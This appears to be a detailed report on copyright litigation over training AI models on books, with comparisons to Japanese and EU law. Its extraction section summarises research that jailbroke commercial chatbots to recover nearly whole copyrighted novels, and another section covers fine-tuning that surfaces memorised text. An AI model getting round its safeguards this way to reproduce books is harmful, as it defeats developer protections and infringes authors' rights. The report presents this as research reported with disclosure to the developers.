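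To measure market harm, Chhabria compared the actual market with one in which developers had trained their models without copyrighted books, not one without language models. Suppose a novelist would sell 10,000 copies if there were no language models, 9,000 if models were trained only on books whose copyright had expired, and 8,000 if they were also trained on copyrighted ones. The copying would then account for 1,000 lost sales, not 2,000. The 9,000 figure would be difficult to prove because it depends on a model that nobody has built.

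Meta and the law professors supporting it argued that a model's output can harm the market only if the output itself infringes. Chhabria answered that indirect substitution is still substitution. Earlier courts could ignore indirect substitution because they were usually comparing one book or song with one other, but a model can produce millions of competing works in a fraction of the time.

He attacked the Bartz order most directly on this point. He called Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write an "inapt analogy", because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis".

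Chhabria is persuasive about scale, since no class of schoolchildren could write a million novels in a month. But scale doesn't explain why copyright should protect an author from a book that takes none of her expression. A human novelist may read a hundred spy stories and write a competing one without owing anyone a fee. Chhabria answers that the developer made its model a better competitor by copying whole books, and the Copyright Act regulates copying. A judge who thinks the Act protects only against books that borrow an author's expression will side with Alsup.

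Despite all this, Meta won. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or summary judgment motion, and offered only a few pages from an expert who described reports of AI-written books on Amazon. They did not show that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with theirs, how many sales they were losing, or how much difference training on copyrighted books had made. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3.

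The authors replied that the judge could infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had in the Internet Archive case. Chhabria thought the Second Circuit's inference required far fewer assumptions, because that court only had to suppose that readers would take a free copy of a book instead of paying for one. He would have to suppose that people could and would use Llama in particular to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of ones by human authors, including the plaintiffs, and that training on copyrighted books made Llama meaningfully better at writing them.

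Chhabria wrote that the ruling established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to build a record for the right one. It binds only the thirteen authors who sued. His prediction that authors will often win with better evidence was not necessary to the result, so other judges don't have to follow it.

Buying and scanning books would not protect a company from a claim that training on them dilutes the market, because the number of novels its model can write doesn't depend on whether the books were bought or pirated. Before a judge who agreed with Chhabria, the company would need evidence about sales, as Meta had, and would probably face better-prepared opponents than Meta did.

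### Pirated downloads in Kadrey

Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about pirate libraries. The authors argued that Meta should lose automatically because it had not started with authorised copies. He replied that calling the downloads piracy "begs the question", since the point of fair use is to decide whether the copying was unlawful.

He accepted that downloading from a pirate library is a separate use from training, but held that a court must still judge the downloading by its ultimate purpose. He cited Bartz as contrary authority. He concluded that the downloads were transformative because the training was.

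The source was still relevant. It might show bad faith, although he doubted that bad faith should matter much. The source would matter more if Meta's visits had supported the pirate libraries, for instance through advertising income, or had helped other people get books without paying. The authors had no evidence of either.

Alsup had said that each pirated file displaced a sale, "copy for copy". Chhabria thought that the loss of isolated sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative use. To explain why purpose matters, he imagined a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library solely to write an article about pirate libraries. He thought the downloading would almost certainly be fair use, but conceded that the researcher would have a harder time than Meta getting the books elsewhere.

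Some of the difference between the rulings comes from the evidence. Anthropic kept books that it had decided never to train on. Two Meta employees said that, as far as they knew, the company had used all of its downloads for training or related experiments, and the authors could not contradict them. Chhabria wrote that even if Meta had a few unused copies, fair use does not require a copier to make as few copies as possible. He might have been less favorable to a permanent general-purpose library, but he did not have to decide that question.

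His approach makes buying books less useful as a legal precaution. If the purpose of training justifies both the pirated file and the scan, the company that spent millions of dollars on paperbacks has gained little on the central question of fair use. By scanning paperbacks, it did avoid side claims such as the one that Meta distributed the authors' books while downloading them. Meta used BitTorrent, which by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. An engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading of finished files, but apparently not of files still in progress. The distribution claim stayed in the case because neither side had asked for summary judgment on it.

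Meta also defeated a claim that it had removed copyright information from the books. According to Sookman (2025), Chhabria dismissed it on 27 June because the copying was fair use. A developer whose software strips the copyright page from its scans would have the same argument, but only if its training is fair use.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The case against Ross concerns a different kind of text and AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial decision. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions.

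Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to write memos that would teach its system which passages answered which questions. LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a form its software could learn from, but did not show the headnotes to its users.

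Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, first declined to resolve fair use without a trial. In February 2025 he changed his mind and granted most of Thomson Reuters's motion (Bibas, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that he found the use commercial and not transformative because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. He rejected the argument that the headnotes were only an intermediate step.

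Bibas gave the market factor the most weight. He considered the market for legal research and a potential market for headnotes as AI training data, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor*. Alsup and Chhabria later refused to count a market for works as AI training data. Bibas differed from them partly because he had already found the use not transformative, which removes the objection that counting lost licensing fees would be circular.

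Lawyers cautioned at the time against reading much into the decision. In *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025), the law firm Debevoise predicted that a case about generative AI would probably turn out very differently. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, described Ross's technology as a niche application and pointed out that Ross was already bankrupt.

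### The appeal

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. At oral argument, its lawyer, Mark Davies, told the judges that other district courts had called training "spectacularly transformational" and "highly transformational", phrases close to Alsup's and Chhabria's words. The judges were more interested in the finished product. In the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Judge Emil Bove asks several times how Ross's search engine would differ from Westlaw for someone logging in each morning. Davies eventually answered that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same".

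On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that Ross's use of the 2,243 at issue was not fair use. She also noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", meaning that it created no new expression and returned only passages from existing opinions.

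*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court treated intermediate copying. The judges accepted that using headnotes in training "arguably" differed a little from showing them to lawyers. But they found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helped people find relevant law, the same purpose Westlaw used them for.

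Ross relied on Google Books and the software cases without success. Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them, whereas Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The software companies had needed to copy code to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. But Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from the opinions, which are free for anyone to use. It took the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court held that ease does not justify copying.

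The appeals court disagreed with Bibas on one factor:

| Factor | Bibas, February 2025 | Third Circuit, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

Judge Bibas had found that the third factor, the amount used, favored Ross because the public never saw the headnotes. Ross stressed on appeal that it had taken only about 22,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or 0.08%, though that was nearly one for each memo. The appeals court instead asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had because the judicial opinions were free and Ross's purpose was not transformative.

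Brinsa reports that Thomson Reuters won on the market factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That is enough to decide the factor without a separate market for training data. Bove had raised the training market at the hearing, and Davies gave the usual reply that it would be circular to count a new use against the person who thought of it. Thomson Reuters did have some supporting evidence, because it had used headnotes to train its own AI search feature.

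### How far the appeal ruling reaches

Two advocacy groups have read the decision in opposite ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says that the court "gets merger wrong" and does a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the wording would effectively protect the idea. The rule is a serious objection to copyright in a one-sentence summary of a court's holding, but it has almost no bearing on a novel.

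The Copyright Alliance sees the ruling as a warning to companies that make chatbots, as its lawyer Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected parties in the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

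The ruling threatens some AI products much more than others because the court compared the purpose of the finished product with that of the copied work. Chhabria made the same comparison when he contrasted Llama's many uses with reading a novel, so a general-purpose chatbot should still pass. A narrower product is at greater risk. Suppose a company buys second-hand legal treatises, scans them, pulps the paper and trains a tool that it sells to law firms as a replacement for those treatises. Alsup might approve the library scans, but the training copies would look a lot like Ross's, and owning the books would not help.

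Chhabria had anticipated a version of this problem in a footnote. He said that training a model designed to produce works that compete with its training data could be less transformative than training a general-purpose model, though probably still somewhat transformative.

The sentence about ease could also count against developers who train models on books. Alsup thought it was enough that copying the books was reasonably necessary, even if Anthropic had alternatives. A judge in Philadelphia might give those alternatives more weight. The developer would have a better answer than Ross did, because most modern books have no free substitute, and a model trained only on older books would probably perform worse.

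In April 2026, the Third Circuit held that UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes, was likely to succeed with a fair use defence for republishing technical standards that had become part of those codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that UpCodes's purpose was to tell people what the law is, and that the owner of the standards had failed to prove harm.

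How Ross obtained the headnotes counted slightly against it. Brinsa describes a footnote about employees who tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login or while hiding whom they worked for. The court said this hurt Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters. A company that buys its books openly avoids this problem, and one that buys through intermediaries to hide its identity probably does too, since booksellers don't restrict who may own a paperback.

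### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major ruling may come from Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation. As of November 2026, the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild.

Two outside briefs filed in October take different views of the California decisions. In one, Sag argues that Alsup and Chhabria applied a rule that courts have used for two decades, under which technical copying that communicates none of an author's expression to a new audience is fair unless it significantly harms the market. He calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits poorly with individual rights, because an author owns the copyright in particular books, while a flood of machine-written thrillers affects everyone who writes thrillers, including those whose books no developer copied. Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances,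 which leaves room for an author who can show that a model's output replaces her own work.

The Copyright Alliance argues that training is not transformative, and that finding it transformative would not decide the case. It also argues that *Warhol* has weakened the older decisions OpenAI relies on, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. As evidence that companies can and do pay for training material, it cites licensing deals between the New York Times and Amazon, and between Universal Music and Stability AI. Sag answers that companies buy some licences only to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so those licences do not prove that a wider market exists.

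Stein must follow the Second Circuit, but not the California judges or the Third Circuit. That includes the Second Circuit's view in the Internet Archive case that a copier has to disprove market harm in every format. An author who argues dilution with incomplete figures is therefore better off in New York than in San Francisco, although OpenAI could still rely on Chhabria's distinction between a free copy of a book and a competing new book.

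Like Meta, OpenAI downloaded pirated books, so Judge Stein can decide the case without considering scans. His treatment of the downloads still matters to developers with scanned books, because having paid for each book would help their fair use defense much more if acquisition counts as a separate use.

The dispute over training has done little to test Alsup's approval of scanning. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria disagreed with the *Bartz* order's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write and with its treatment of pirated downloads. He did not mention its holding on purchased print books, an issue his case did not raise.

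### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office addressed some of these questions on 9 May 2025, about six weeks before the two California rulings, when it released a pre-publication version of the third part of its study *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on generative AI training. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day, and she sued to challenge the dismissal.

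The report is advice. A judge may adopt its reasoning if it is persuasive, but doesn't have to, and the government's own brief in the OpenAI litigation is friendlier to developers. The Office concluded that some training will be fair and some will not, depending on the works, their source, the purpose of the model and the controls on its output. It rejected the argument that training is inherently transformative because it resembles human learning. On market harm it went further than either California judge:

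| Claimed harm | Alsup | Chhabria | Copyright Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reproduces an author's text | Would have been a different case | Counts, but Llama reproduced too little | Counts |
| Lost fees for training licences | Does not count | Does not count | Counts where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop |
| Competing works that copy no particular book | Does not count | Counts, but the authors lacked evidence | Counts |

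The Office acknowledged that its view of dilution was new to the courts. It also said the market factor might favour a developer if the obstacles to licensing a certain kind of work proved insurmountable. A developer would offer evidence such as Meta's failed talks with publishers, but each new licensing deal makes it harder to argue that the obstacles are insurmountable.

None of the three harms depends on how the developer got its books. A company that bought and scanned them would avoid the Office's objection to pirated sources, but it would still have to explain why it trained on them without a licence.

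## Do trained models reproduce books or compete with them?

Trained models can both reproduce books and compete with them. In 2025 researchers recovered nearly the whole text of two copyrighted novels from one of Anthropic's Claude models after defeating its safeguards. In blind tests, readers have often preferred passages by models to passages by trained writers. Books with a substantial amount of AI text now account for about a fifth of sales in a large sample of recent self-published fiction on Amazon.

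It is less clear how much of this would matter in court. Judge Alsup approved the training copies in a case where nobody claimed that Claude gave users infringing text, and he did not count competition from new works as a harm.

### Recovering books from commercial models

A model has memorised a passage if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode the text. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed memorisation in the authors' favour, so proof of it alone would add little to a similar case, but proof of extraction could add a lot.

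In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, and mostly chose titles that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised heavily. They supplied only a short opening passage from each book, so any further text came from the model.

They counted a passage only if it matched the book almost word for word, in the right order, for at least 100 words. Researchers usually accept about 38 words as proof of memorisation, so this was a strict test. The score is the share of the book's words that fall in such passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

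| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed to start? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

A jailbreak is a manipulated request that gets past a model's safety training. For this book, the researchers needed 258 attempts to find one that worked on Claude and 5,179 to find one that worked on GPT-4.1, which then refused to continue after the first chapter.

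*Harry Potter* was one of the most fully recovered books. Claude also produced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of two books whose copyright has expired, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. None of the models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan. Even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

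As a check, the researchers also tried to get the models to reproduce a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and failed as expected.

The table isn't a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. They recovered more from GPT-4.1 when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter, so a low score may only mean that one method failed.

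Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service, though the researchers do not link the removal to their warning. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

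These results don't contradict the *Bartz* order, but they show that Anthropic's safeguards could fail on a model it was selling when Alsup ruled. An author who cited the results would still have to show that a model reproduces her own book, and the study included none of the nine books in *Bartz*.

Anthropic would answer that ordinary customers don't jailbreak a chatbot and spend $120 to read a novel they could buy second-hand for a few dollars. That is a good answer for Claude but a weaker one for Gemini, which produced three-quarters of a novel without a jailbreak and for less than the price of a paperback. However, the researchers had to work around a filter that sometimes cut off Gemini's replies, and a reader would still be missing a quarter of the text.

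### The dispute over fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, or train them further on the customer's own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether this brings out memorised books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that they had left out of the fine-tuning data.

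Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the longest unbroken passage that any of the models reproduced was more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels had about the same effect, but machine-written stories had much less. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on real books causes models to reproduce text they had memorised in their original training.

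They also reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the January study, disputes that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) because it includes any match of five words or more, which could be a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table". The researchers pooled these matches from 100 attempts at each passage. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, they reported that the model reproduced 20% to 51% of the book, although no single attempt matched more than 20 words of its passage in a row.

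Cooper also thinks the summaries may have given away some of the text. A summary that mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh makes it easy to write a sentence that matches the book by chance. Nobody could read a book recovered this way, because the fragments are scattered through other text and putting them in order requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book.

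Liu and colleagues address some of this in the current version of their paper, which breaks down the matches by length. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, passages of 50 words or more made up only 5.6% of the matched text, or roughly 3% of an average book. But in GPT-4o's output, such passages covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. They also scored each model's output against unrelated books and got about 11%, far below their main results.

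That control accounts for coincidence but not for the summaries, because the summaries described a different book from the one in the comparison. Cooper wanted them to run the whole procedure on a book published after the models' training, as the January study did. Until someone does, the 85–90% figure is poor evidence of how much of a book a model has memorized. The long passages are good evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction.

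The distinction already matters to lawyers. Cooper wrote the critique after people considering lawsuits asked about citing the paper. Until December 2025, Cooper worked for Microsoft, a defendant in some of the copyright cases, but the objections concern arithmetic and method, which anyone can check.

The long passages that models can reproduce are hard to reconcile with what developers told the Copyright Office in 2023. OpenAI said its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar claim. A model that can produce hundreds of consecutive words from a novel must hold them in some form, whether or not that form is legally a copy.

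Liu and colleagues, who include the Columbia law professor Jane Ginsburg, also draw on the Google Books litigation. The Second Circuit approved Google's scans partly because Google kept them secure, and it said that exposing enough of the text to compete with the books could outweigh a transformative purpose. On this view, a model from which users can extract books is like a poorly secured collection of scans. The comparison is fair, but Google's critics could only speculate about hackers, and a plaintiff against an AI company would need evidence that customers actually extract books.

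Eighty of the 81 titles are in Books3 or LibGen, and the researchers infer that the models trained on complete pirated copies. But a model trained on a purchased scan could memorise the same sentences, so buying the books would not help a developer here, and the output doesn't show where the text came from.

Popular books were much easier to recover. The share recovered rose with a book's number of ratings on the book-review site Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70). Famous authors therefore have the best chance of proving reproduction, but Judge Chhabria thought less famous authors were more likely to lose sales to competing AI books.

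### Which writing do readers prefer?

Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty, who both worked on the fine-tuning paper, also worked on the main studies of competition. The first, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, working from descriptions of real passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

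The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing which ones a model had written. The writers never judged their own work. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgments on 240 pairs.

| Judges | Question | Chose the model, before fine-tuning | Chose the model, after fine-tuning |
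| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The researchers mainly report odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. The first column of percentages is converted from those ratios. For example, the trained writers' ratio of 8.16 on style after fine-tuning means they chose the model 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The ratio divides the odds of picking the model by the odds of picking the writer, so it counts the same preference twice.

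A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), used the same 28 expert writers and a smaller panel of 131 general readers. The writers chose human writing in 82.7% of cases before the model was fine-tuned and the model's writing in 62% afterwards. In interviews, some of them said that learning what they had chosen made them doubt their own judgment. In a separate New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared passages, and 54% preferred the ones by AI.

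Generating text with the models was also cheap. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. At the study's rate for writers, that many words would cost $25,000. The model costs don't include turning raw passages into a novel, which could be most of the work.

An author suing over lost sales would run into several problems with this study. The human passages were imitations by writers early in their careers, so no reader compared a model's imitation of Margaret Atwood with a new passage by Atwood. People buy novels partly because of who wrote them, and these readers didn't know who wrote the passages. Preferring 450 words in a blind test doesn't show that a reader would buy a book. The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

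The fine-tuning results concern a different use from the one Alsup approved. Training a model on everything one novelist has written so that it can imitate her is closer to the narrow product that Chhabria thought would have a weaker defence. Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model has a stronger claim to fair use than one like this.

### What has happened to book sales?

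Amazon listed about 120,000 new e-books a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 a month in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The summary describes *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), which found that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text and that readers used those books less than others. Authors who were already publishing before the increase have since released more books, without cutting their output of books free of AI text.

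They measured use by counting readers' ratings because they did not have sales figures. An earlier version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), suggested that language models could raise the value readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half, but the revised paper calls the gain from AI books modest. Authors' income can fall even if they write as many books as before, since they may sell fewer copies of each.

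Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (July 2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, obtained the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran each one through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the results to daily Amazon sales figures supplied by one of the five biggest publishers.

Books in which Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year.

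The finding closest to Chhabria's idea of dilution is that, among books with no detected AI text, average revenue fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. The researchers compared each book's revenue up to 90 days after release, so that older titles had no advantage. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where average revenue rose by 35%. AI books had reached that genre later, and to a lesser extent, than the others.

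The researchers describe these results as associations. Their figure for the growth in the number of books, 38-fold in three years, is a running total that starts with the first three months of 2023, so even a steady flow of new books would have produced 13-fold growth. The revenue comparison avoids this problem, but genres that attract AI books may also differ from others in ways that depress sales.

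The AI detector, Pangram, is another weak point. In the reader study, it flagged 97% of passages by ordinary models but only 3% of those by fine-tuned ones. The sales study used a newer version with a very low reported error rate. If that version still misses fine-tuned writing, some books in the "no AI" group are partly machine-written, and not all of the fall in revenue is a loss to human authors.

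Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. Such phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the top 50 with none, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. This suggests that successful AI novels reuse more existing language, but the researchers say these results can't establish that any of them copied a particular book.

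The sales figures show that AI-generated and human-written books sell in the same market, and that the human-written ones are earning less. A judge who agreed with Chhabria would find these figures more useful than anything the plaintiffs in the Meta case offered, while one who agreed with Alsup would find them irrelevant.

Chhabria wanted to know how one company's model had affected the plaintiffs' sales, but the sales records don't show which model wrote a book. They also can't supply his comparison with models trained without copyrighted books. Most of the authors in the leading cases also publish through traditional houses, which the study hardly covers.

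The best evidence for that comparison may be in the developers' files. Authors who obtained tests like Anthropic's, which compared how different categories of book affected its models, could at least show how much worse a model writes without their kind of book. They would then need an economist to estimate how many fewer copies the weaker model's novels would have sold.

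## What rules apply to scanned books outside the United States?

Fair use is American law, so it protects only copying that takes place in the United States. Japan, the European Union and the United Kingdom instead have lists of specific exceptions, and copying without permission has to fit one of them. None of these exceptions clearly lets a company turn purchased books into a permanent digital library for its staff, which is what Judge Alsup approved. But Japan and the EU have exceptions for analysing works by computer, and these probably make some scanning for AI training lawful.

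### Japan

Japanese readers call cutting up and scanning their own books *jisui*, or "cooking for yourself". Around 2010, companies began to do this for them. A customer sent in a book, and the company cut off the spine, scanned the pages and delivered a file. Seven writers and manga artists, including the novelist Keigo Higashino, sued two of these companies. The Tokyo District Court ruled for the authors on 30 September 2013, and the Intellectual Property High Court upheld the result on 22 October 2014.

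Article 30 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people copy works for use at home or in a similarly small circle, but the person who will use the copy has to make it. Companies that scanned books for customers argued that they were only helping the customers make their own copies. The courts disagreed, because the companies did the cutting and scanning as a business and the customers only placed orders. Customers could legally have cut up and scanned the same books themselves for private use.

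The High Court also rejected the defence that, because the number of copies stays the same, scanning a book and discarding the paper is not reproduction. It held that making the new copy is reproduction, however many copies remain, since the new copy can be used repeatedly. The defence was very close to Alsup's copy count, but Alsup used the count only as evidence of fairness, and the Japanese court had no general fairness test in which to use it.

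Japan later added Article 30-4, which took effect in 2019 and covers uses such as information analysis. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, lists three conditions: the use must not be for enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, must not go beyond what its purpose requires, and must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Training a model on text generally qualifies because nobody reads the work.

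Unlike the private-use exception in Article 30, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act doesn't depend on who makes the copy or whether they bought the book. A contractor could therefore probably cut up and scan a novel for an AI developer, even though scanning it for an owner who wanted to read it would infringe. An engineer who opens the scan to read it is enjoying the work in the statute's sense, so the exception wouldn't cover a general staff library.

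The boundary is less clear when a developer wants its model to imitate particular books. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that the exception does not cover training done partly to output a work's own expression. Yamada cites a more permissive reading, under which even that training involves no enjoyment and the law should deal with the output when somebody uses it.

### Scanning and mining in the European Union

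EU law gives authors the right to control reproduction "in whole or in part" and in any form. Many member states let individuals make private copies, but companies can't use that exception. The most useful exceptions for a developer are those for text and data mining in the 2019 copyright directive, which defines the term as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends.

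Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, that mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access, but copyright owners can't opt out. Article 4 is open to anyone, including businesses, under tighter conditions:

- The copier must have lawful access to the work.
- The copyright owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it.
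- The copier may keep the copies only for as long as mining requires.

A shop-bought paperback should satisfy the first condition. The second is harder for a developer to check. A reservation for online material has to be machine-readable. For other works, the directive's preamble accepts a contract or a unilateral declaration, so a notice on the copyright page is probably enough. Penguin Random House began printing one in 2024. Such a notice has little legal effect on an American buyer, but in the EU it could remove the exception. Most second-hand books are too old to carry one, and it isn't settled whether a declaration on a publisher's website would cover a paperback printed in 1995.

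The third condition rules out a permanent library like Anthropic's, and Article 4 does not justify scans that a company never means to train on. The EU rule is almost the reverse of Alsup's, because it protects scans as material for mining but not as a library.

The exception probably covers scanning printed books, because Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of" mining, and a printed book has to be scanned before it can be mined. However, the definition of mining refers to text "in digital form", so a strict reader could say that the exception begins only after somebody has lawfully digitised the book.

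The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reasoned similarly in *Technische Universität Darmstadt v. Eugen Ulmer* (2014). A university library had scanned a history textbook so that visitors could read it on terminals in the building, and had turned down the publisher's offer of an e-book. The court held that the right to show books on terminals would mean little without a right to digitise them, and that an unaccepted licence offer didn't take that right away. The ruling doesn't allow a library to digitise its whole collection, and the court noted with approval a German rule that capped simultaneous readers at the number of print copies.

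### The first EU opinion on AI training

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. In its first case on the subject, *Like Company v. Google Ireland*, a Hungarian website operator alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers training on protected works generally lawful under the mining exception, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

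He thinks that making training copies involves reproduction, so a developer needs the exception. He also concludes that training satisfies the "three-step test", which confines exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice its owner. An American judge worried about market dilution might well have decided the last two steps differently.

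Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes the two limits he would impose. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. For scanned books, this is closer to Judge Alsup's position than to Judge Chhabria's, because a good purpose would not excuse using a pirated source.

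The opinion doesn't bind the court, though the court often follows its advisers' opinions. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) calls the training questions hypothetical and warns that some of his views on such questions are provisional. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles. Rijo (2026) also points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the claim rests on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses, not on copyright in the articles. The judges could therefore decide the case without ruling on training.

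### Replacing, lending and reselling copies

An EU court would probably not accept Alsup's point that the scan replaced the book. In *Art & Allposters v. Pictoright* (2015), a company bought licensed paper posters and used a chemical process to transfer the ink from the paper to canvas. The image disappeared from the paper, so the number of copies did not increase. The Court of Justice still held that the canvas was a new object, which the artists' consent to the sale of the posters did not cover. A scan differs even more from the object the author sold, because it does not keep even the original ink.

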